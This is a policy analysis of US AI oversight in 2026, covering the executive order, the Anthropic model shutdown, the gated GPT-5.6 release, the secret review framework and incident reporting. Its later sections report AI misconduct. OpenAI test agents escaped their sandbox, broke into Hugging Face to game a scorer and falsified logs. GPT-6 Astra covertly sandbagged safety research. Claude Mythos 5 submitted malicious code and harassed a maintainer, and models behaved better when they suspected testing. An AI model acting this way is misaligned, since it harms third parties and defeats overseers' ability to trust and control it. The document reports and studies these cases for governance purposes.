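Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. Most of the order concerns the defence of computer networks, but section 3 deals with new models. That section gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the agency that defends civilian networks 60 days to develop a classified set of tests of a model's advanced cyber abilities. A model that scores above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, the military's signals-intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other security officials and the president's science adviser. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, has a consulting role in the programme as a whole, but the order does not name it among those the director must consult on a particular model.

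The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask whether a model under development is covered. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and can work with the government to choose those partners.

A threshold based on ability avoids the main weakness of the 10^26 threshold, because it can catch a model that gained its hacking skill from later training that used little compute. But a company cannot know in advance whether its model will qualify, and since the benchmark is secret, it may have to ask the government even after training. The 30 days are a maximum with no minimum, and the order doesn't specify what happens if officials run out of time or dislike what they find. The Congressional Research Service saw possible gaps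 if major developers declined to take part, if officials drew the criteria narrowly, or if the review was too short to find the risks. It also noted that the order provided no new money.

Section 3 ends by stating that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That clause limits only section 3. A later section preserves every agency's existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days after the signing.

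### The shutdown of Anthropic's models

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a directive at 5:21pm on 12 June to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

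The US government had early access to Fable 5 and, in the weeks before launch, worked with Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards. The warning the government acted on came from Amazon rather than from this early access. Amazon's researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

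The administration and Anthropic disagree about how serious the warning was. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) gives the administration's account that Amazon raised its concerns and Anthropic failed to respond seriously. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but its claim is specific enough for others to check, and the government did not publish its evidence. Based on the public information, the episode looks more like a false alarm than a timely warning.

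The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. This law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often sent such letters to makers of chips and chip equipment about particular customers in China. A letter covering every foreigner, including those living in the United States, was unprecedented and in practice amounted to a product recall.

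On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign employees. On 30 June, the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after a nineteen-day absence. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official testing. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were already that good, the promises may have mattered more than the filter. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the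 result a "fragile truce". In his 26 June letter, Lutnick had reserved the right to change the licence terms and, at any time, the list of approved organisations.

Customers suffered most of the harm. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and many organisations had no warning that the US government could cut off a supplier. Allied governments and companies that used the models for cyber defence also lost access. At the end of June, Anthropic was still negotiating to restore its foreign Glasswing partners' access to Mythos 5.

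### The gated release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the general public. OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and was limiting the launch "at their request". It had told the government who the partners were. OpenAI also said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, developers and businesses.

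The government, again concerned about cybersecurity, had seen this model well before its release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the Anthropic shutdown, that the White House had previewed the model's abilities, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed it with Lutnick on 24 June.

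The government restricted the release by asking OpenAI, without using any formal power, two weeks after showing what it could do to a company that displeased it. The restriction also ended informally. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) gave 9 July as the date of the broad release. The thirteen-day delay lost OpenAI some sales and kept everyone outside the partner group from using the model early, but it was much less disruptive than the Anthropic shutdown because nobody had yet built anything on GPT-5.6.

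Both episodes took place before the framework was ready, so they reflect an improvised system. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) called that system a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework had been completed by the deadline, but Axios could not learn from the White House what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day, officials briefed a group of invited companies. They would give details only to companies taking part, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

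Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended or heard about those meetings. They told Axios' *Scoop* that a covered model is a closed model (one whose weights the company keeps to itself) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30-day review, the government would store the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and keep detailed logs of access. Officials from several agencies would take part, with no single office in charge. Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, rather than early versions.

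The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Yet review before release matters most for these models, because the government could switch Fable 5 off, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. One explanation for the exclusion is that many of the best open models are Chinese, and their makers would not volunteer for an American review. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy told Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that the framework was never the right tool for them. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

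Pressure to publish the framework continued into the autumn. In September, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the text released, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). It does not seem to have been published by early December.

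### Licensing in all but name

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, had already made the main case against the system in August, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. His argument rests on the sequence of events, in which Commerce punished one company, a second then accepted a delay, and the press reported the government's approval of its launch as a matter of course. A president with this power could approve a friendly company's model and hold back a rival's, or name one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the other's. Conner wants Congress to hold hearings and to give the executive a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and judicial review. Several bills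 before Congress would put some form of review into law.

Some free-market critics use almost the same words. Adam Thierer, who defends permissionless innovation, told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter regulation, wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only the companies can read it.

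"Licensing" is a fair description of June and July, when two companies could not offer their best models to the public until officials agreed. The period since August is harder to judge because outsiders cannot tell how many models the government has reviewed or whether it has delayed any.

Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that it is reasonable to review powerful models before release. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes a test of whether such a review is a governance process or merely official discretion. A developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer five questions:

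1. What makes a model covered? The government should name the kinds of ability that trigger a review, so that a developer can predict before training ends whether its model will qualify.
2. How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out? The company should be free to release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons.
3. Who decides which organisations get early access, and by what criteria? Roughly 100 had it in early August, with no published criteria.
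4. What can a developer do if it thinks a decision is wrong? It needs written reasons, a way out of the restriction and an appeal to another authority.
5. What will the public learn, and when? The minimum is yearly figures on reviews and their outcomes, and prompt notice of any restriction.

The order's text answers part of the second question, with its limit of 30 days, and little else.

Defenders of the secrecy told The Daily Signal that it protects national security and that the document will change as the technology does. A commentary in Semafor defends the administration on the grounds that there is not yet much to hide, comparing the state of AI with aviation in the 1920s. Winter and Bullock also want officials to be able to update rules quickly. A company that knew the exact benchmark could train a model to score just below the threshold.

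These are good reasons to classify the tests. They are much weaker reasons to hide deadlines, appeals and the criteria for access, as Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told the Daily Signal. The government already makes this distinction in export controls. As De Mooy points out, it has for decades published the key lengths that trigger the encryption rules while keeping its assessment methods classified. Officials could publish an outline and still revise it every few months. Secrecy may also reduce what the government sees, since companies that have not been briefed may decide not to opt in.

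### CAISI's reduced role

CAISI was the obvious body to run the reviews because it had already tested models under voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. In the spring, the Commerce Department announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes how the administration sidelined it. In April, the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May, the Commerce Department took the details of the new agreements off its website without explanation.

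Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI in June to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the new order. The Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible, saying that its findings help other researchers and that it had warned businesses about security flaws in the Chinese DeepSeek models. Ro Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked Commerce in August to justify the removal of two CAISI leaders and the block on reports.

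CAISI has continued to publish some of its work. The news list of NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, includes later assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two open models from the Chinese company Z.ai, and a joint study with the UK AI Security Institute. It lists no comparable assessment of a new American model since the order. The public therefore knows that CAISI viewed Fable 5's safeguards favourably only because Anthropic reported it.

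By December, CAISI had been renamed CAISSI. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reported in November that the federal government had begun replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a term that some experts consider more aspirational than accurate. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is still industry's main contact for testing and leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, with a focus on cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks. This leaves the classified cyber benchmark to the NSA and its partners, so knowledge of a single model is split between at least two agencies.

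### The limits of a cyber review before release

The imagined company from earlier commits to a training run on 1 March 2027 and starts selling the model on 20 September. If it joined the American framework, gave trusted partners the model on 6 September, two weeks before the public, and gave the government the full 30 days before that, officials would receive the model on 7 August.

| Event | EU's AI Office learns by | US reviewers learn by |
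|---|---|---|
| Company commits to the training run, 1 March | 15 March | 7 August |
| A test shows a jump in hacking skill, 10 May | 20 September | 7 August |
| Employees begin using the model, 12 July | 20 September | 7 August, if officials ask |
| Thieves copy the weights, 1 November | 13 November | No duty to report |

For assessing hacking skill, the American review is about six weeks faster and lets officials test the model themselves instead of relying on the company's report, but these advantages depend on the company's consent. The framework is much worse for visibility into training runs than the European rules or the reporting rule that Commerce drafted in 2024. The order would let a company discuss a model still under development, but officials seem to prefer nearly finished ones.

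The larger gap in the framework is internal deployment, because the 30-day period never starts for a model with no planned release, such as Anthropic's Model 2. The export-control letter came closer to regulating internal use, because it cut off access for Anthropic's foreign employees. But the restriction was based on nationality, so American staff could have continued the same work, however risky.

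The secure storage and access logs protect only the copy the government holds. Biden's order required companies to report how they protected their own weights, but no known part of the new framework requires this.

A cyber benchmark gives some information about loss of control, since a model that can break into other people's networks may also be able to break out of its developer's. But METR's warning about rogue deployments concerned motive as well as ability, and a hacking score does not show whether a model would deceive its developer or whether the company's monitoring would notice. De Mooy adds that some risks arise only when many agents work together, sharing tools and data, and a test of a single model can miss them. During OpenAI's own testing, its agents broke into Hugging Face, and a review tied to release has no reason to cover that stage.

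In the autumn, CAISI issued recommended practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. These address the right stage, but they are only guidance and do not require companies to tell the government about incidents. Anthropic's June promises cover jailbreaks and misuse by outsiders, but not a model that escapes the control of the company's own staff.

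## What outside investigators found inside OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and no US law clearly required the company to explain how. The fullest public accounts come from OpenAI and from three researchers it gave access. METR also spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Both companies gave access voluntarily, and both could remove non-public information from what the investigators published.

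### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it never meant to release. It ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sealed environment, without the safeguards in the customer versions. Some of the exercises were impossible. Agents found ways to leave each other messages and to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems, where they obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories.

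*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises between 29 July and 16 August. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research. They had access to more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI had restricted access to the internal model, so they could not run it, and they had to ask for data instead of searching the company's systems themselves.

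About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent took on the role of coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments. Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway.

The investigators also corrected the first public explanation of the motive. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that the models were so fixed on the test that they broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could pass off cheated answers as honest ones. They expected the scorer to read their logs, which it probably never did, and some practised falsifying them. The investigators found small falsified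 passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts.

These findings have weaknesses. Nobody could read all the transcripts, so the investigators had AI agents do much of the analysis, using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice. They also had too little data at first, about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a much larger set for their third visit. They learned only then that a word they had taken for a stage of the agents' project was the name of an agent, usually the coordinator. The original plan had allowed for only two days on the premises.

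OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions, nearly all about what the agents did and why. The agreement did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's response, or anything before 26 June or after 13 July. OpenAI is therefore the main public source on what it knew before the attack.

### Who knew, and when

OpenAI was fairly candid about the missed warnings in its technical report of 26 August. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found instances of agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal service, responders found that the agents had also gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline and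 fixed the flaws it had found. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. The search began with an alert about different activity aimed at OpenAI's own systems. Staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies compared their findings.

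| Who | When | What they learned | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI team | About 26 May | Agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet | Internal observation |
| OpenAI's incident responders | 27 June and 5 July | Agents had misused an internal service, then taken control of it | Internal alerts |
| Hugging Face | By 13 July | An unknown AI system had broken in | Its own detection |
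| Law enforcement | By 16 July | The same | Report from Hugging Face |
| The public | 16 July | The same | Hugging Face's announcement |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 20 July | OpenAI's agents were probably responsible | Joint investigation |
| European Commission | Before OpenAI's announcement | An incident involving OpenAI's models | Article 55 of the AI Act, if it covers internal tests |
| The public | 21 July | OpenAI's responsibility | OpenAI's choice |
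| US authorities | By the end of that week | Details unpublished | No general federal duty |
| California | By 21 July, with the public | OpenAI's responsibility | No report required under SB 53, according to state officials |
| METR and Redwood Research | From 29 July | Transcripts, messages and staff accounts | Agreement with OpenAI |
| The public | 5 and 26 August | Warning signs since May, then the full reports | OpenAI's choice |

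Hugging Face announced the break-in in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) without knowing whose model was behind it. A Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each reported their incidents before these became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. That leaves a window of about a day for OpenAI's report. The account of contact with US authorities is vaguer. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The public learned about the events of May from a conference talk by OpenAI staff on 5 August, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

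OpenAI went public a day after it understood what had happened, well within the 15 days California allows and the five days the EU's Code of Practice gives for a serious cybersecurity breach. But those deadlines start when a company learns of the incident, so they don't cover the weeks in which it has the evidence and misreads it.

A duty to report near misses might have helped. If OpenAI had been required to report the takeover of its internal service within five days of finding it on 5 July, the notice would have been due on 10 July, the day before agents got into Hugging Face's systems. With a 72-hour deadline, it would have been due on 8 July. Officials could have asked why the company was restarting the tests after two days, though they might not have understood the danger any better than OpenAI's responders did.

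The delay also depended on the victim. Hugging Face has a security team that noticed the intruders and cut them off. In the spring, OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages, and the public learned of this only in September, from Reuters. OpenAI has since filed an incident report with the Commission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A Commission spokesperson would not say when OpenAI filed it, so outsiders cannot judge whether the company met its duty to report "without undue delay".

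### California's decision and its lawsuit

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, California officials said SB 53 did not require a report, Pho wrote in Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, so only the law's fourth category, deception that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, could apply.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had already argued in July that the law may not have applied. One of their reasons was that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Sixteen days after the hearing, Wijk and colleagues published strong evidence that the agents had. This evidence supports Arnold and Llerena's main complaint, that a company has to file a report only after establishing the difficult facts the report is supposed to bring out. It does not settle the legal question, because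 the agents were mostly trying to fool a scorer and a link to catastrophic risk remains difficult to prove.

Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report an event that is unexpected, reveals advanced hacking or biological skill, or exposes a failure of safety or security. A company could send a brief notice first and the details after getting the problem under control, and officials would have the power to investigate. They also point out that the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with other countries that have signed an agreement, so the US government could sign one and learn from the Commission about an accident in San Francisco.

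OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The suit may produce evidence that neither SB 53 nor the outside investigation could, because a court can order OpenAI to hand over internal documents about May and June. But litigation is slow, which makes it a poor way to find out what a model is doing now.

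### How fast Anthropic's research is speeding up

At Anthropic, METR investigated whether AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors. If AI systems do more and more of that work, models could improve faster than anyone outside the company expects.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's investigation took about two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR compared the growth of this score since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

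The score has been growing about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's models now improve in one year by about as much as they used to in two. The interval understates the uncertainty, because other reasonable ways of doing the analysis give figures from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

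The estimate also applies only to well-specified tasks, which have clear answers. This excludes a good deal of research work, such as choosing which problem to study.

Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration. METR is much less certain of its guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace of progress has doubled, AI has added 80% of the old pace and everything else has added 20%. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

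Readers cannot check much of this because of Anthropic's redactions. The company said the redactions were aimed at information that could speed up other developers, a legitimate concern that safety advocates might share. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The forecasters who shortened their timelines in November had not seen this evidence, so they were relying partly on METR's judgment of it.

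### Two versions of Anthropic's August report

METR could also compare Anthropic's public risk report with a private version. In the public report, released in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less confident, with a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from one of the private report's leading indicators that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97.

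The public sentence was consistent with the private estimate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative. In the same review, METR judged that the July models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. METR could compare the public and private versions only because Anthropic had shared the private one, which an official who receives only a company's summary would not have.

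This was METR's second criticism of Anthropic's reasoning on this subject. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people are bad at answering such questions accurately. For example, staff may count time saved on tasks they would not have done without AI.

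On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of its current models, and the policy allows either basis. Letting a company declare a threshold met based on what it expects is useful for early warning, but outsiders cannot easily tell when the company should have done so.

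### Indicators of automated AI research

A government that wanted to follow this trend could ask companies for four kinds of figures.

| Indicator | What is public about Anthropic | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research led by AI | 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings |
| Code written by AI | Over 90% of code contributions in September; daily code per engineer over 45 times the 2024 level | Measures quantity, not value |
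| Computation used | Faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration, according to METR | Commercially sensitive, and says little without the other figures |
| Pace of progress | About twice the earlier pace, according to METR | Depends on tests that strong models outgrow |

The first figure comes from Anthropic's September post on measuring the pace of AI development. It covers work that AI led under human supervision, so it depends heavily on the definition of "led". The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to dismiss as noise, but part of it could come from a change in how the models rate the work.

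The figures on code come from a securities filing that Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The share of code written by AI is of little further use because it cannot exceed 100%, and the amount of code, which has no upper limit, is hard to interpret. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to use an earlier Anthropic figure to infer how much AI was helping the company's researchers, and noted that colleagues disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion.

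One comment on Kwa's post gives a useful check. Suppose that engineers spend half their time writing code and half on everything else, such as design and meetings, and that every piece of code requires as much of the other work as before. Even if AI made the coding instantaneous, they could produce only twice as much code. In general:

maximum increase in output = 1 / share of time spent on other work

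For output to rise 45-fold under these assumptions, the other work could have taken up at most 1/45 of an engineer's time in 2024, or about 53 minutes of a 40-hour week, which is implausible. Either AI has also sped up much of the other work, or engineers now produce a lot of code that needs less thought and is worth less per line, or probably both. The figure alone is not enough to work out how much each contributed. Another comment describes how this can happen: a team uses AI to try out many more product ideas, but finds good ones about as often as before.

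The pace of progress is closest to what a government wants to know, but explaining it requires the other figures. METR could rule out computation as the cause only because it had seen how much Anthropic was using, and it also looked at staffing. With only the code figures, an agency would have learned that something had changed but little about how much. Nor could it have determined from benchmark scores alone whether progress came from automated research or a larger budget. A reporting duty should therefore probably cover all four, with the raw data available on request.

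Lorica asks what counts as AI-driven self-improvement, a question lawmakers would have to answer first. The answer will matter much more if a law restricts the pace of progress, as some proposals would, than if it only requires companies to report figures.

### When the company does not know either

Even complete access to a company's data would not give a government a reliable picture of its models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. METR concluded this from testing public models, which anyone can study.

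A model may also perform below its ability. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research. The company then gave the model matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the tasks were presented as capabilities research and about 10% when they were presented as safety research. It did not disclose its weaker work. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

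Testing Astra only on the safety version would have underestimated its score by more than a third. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The company linked the drop to ethical doubts the model expressed about the work. It found that the gap had grown during reinforcement learning but could not identify the exact cause. It also thought that openly refusing would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. Overseers can deal with an open refusal much more easily because it shows up in the results.

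A company can report only what it knows, but a reporting duty can require it to state how it checked for underperformance. Officials can also repeat a test with a different stated purpose. Because logs at OpenAI were falsified, inspectors should ask for records that the model could not have altered and compare them with the transcripts.

### Accidents during government tests

Government testing also carries risk. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking skill of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, giving it internet access and turning off its safeguards against hacking. During the test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its assessment of the incident.

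The institute later replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The model attacked no less often when it was told that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, although when asked separately it often acknowledged that such an attack would be harmful. A questionnaire about the model's values would therefore have given false reassurance.

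OpenAI and the institute both had good reason to switch off safeguards, since testers learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack. But every additional body that tests models this way is another place from which one could escape. The American state laws require developers to report incidents, so they would not cover an accident at a government laboratory. A government that wants to test dangerous models needs containment at least as good as the companies' and an outside authority to which its testers must report incidents.

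The institute's replay also found that newer Claude models attacked less often. They more often said they were being tested, so although they may be better behaved, some of the improvement may disappear outside a test.

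## Independent evaluators working inside AI companies

The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in spent six days at OpenAI, and METR's study of Anthropic lasted 11 weeks. Embedded evaluators would instead stay at a company and see about as much as its senior staff do. In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for such evaluators, but six companies promised much less in the accord they signed at the White House later that month.

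### From a resignation to an open letter

In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #81*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay with a plan for slowing the development of advanced AI, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk also said development needed to slow down. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists the obstacles: the companies compete with each other and with China, the White House did not want to lose its lead, and Anthropic was approaching a potentially record-breaking sale of shares. OpenAI had put off its own share sale for the year while it worked on safety.

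A company that slows down needs some assurance that its rivals are doing the same, and outside evaluators could provide it. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, cites posts by Amodei, Musk, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as calls for embedding outside organisations. More than 100 people signed the letter, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and a former chief AI officer of the NSA. Many of the other signatories run or work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they have both experience of the work and an interest in the outcome.

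### The accord of 29 September

Eleven days later, President Trump received the company leaders at the White House. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball calls the document they signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but the version Trump posted online is titled "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft did not sign, despite Nadella's post.

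The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four points:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. The company also makes sure that its models do not hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
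3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from these teams and auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

Listed companies check their accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal and external auditors, and a committee of directors. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices, but that these did not prevent the break-in at Hugging Face.

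The accord creates no legal duties, and the White House announced no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves, partly because the models are so complex that outsiders find it hard "to get into" them. The accord's third point nevertheless depends on outsiders getting into the models. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the accord as a start, and its text allows that laws might eventually codify the measures. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a commentary for the free-market Cato Institute, welcomes the accord as a path to self-regulation that leaves other questions open. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the risks.

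### The December deadlines

The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, oversees the accord. It formally adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December it met the six companies, and they agreed on the first dates.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the steps each company will take. By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review its compliance, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task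 force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The dates make the accord harder to ignore, because anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The order of the steps is also awkward. A company may hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor is supposed to check, and the directors may review compliance before anyone has had time to see whether the controls work. Four weeks is a short time to find a qualified auditor, so companies may well choose firms they already know.

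### The Forum's five conditions

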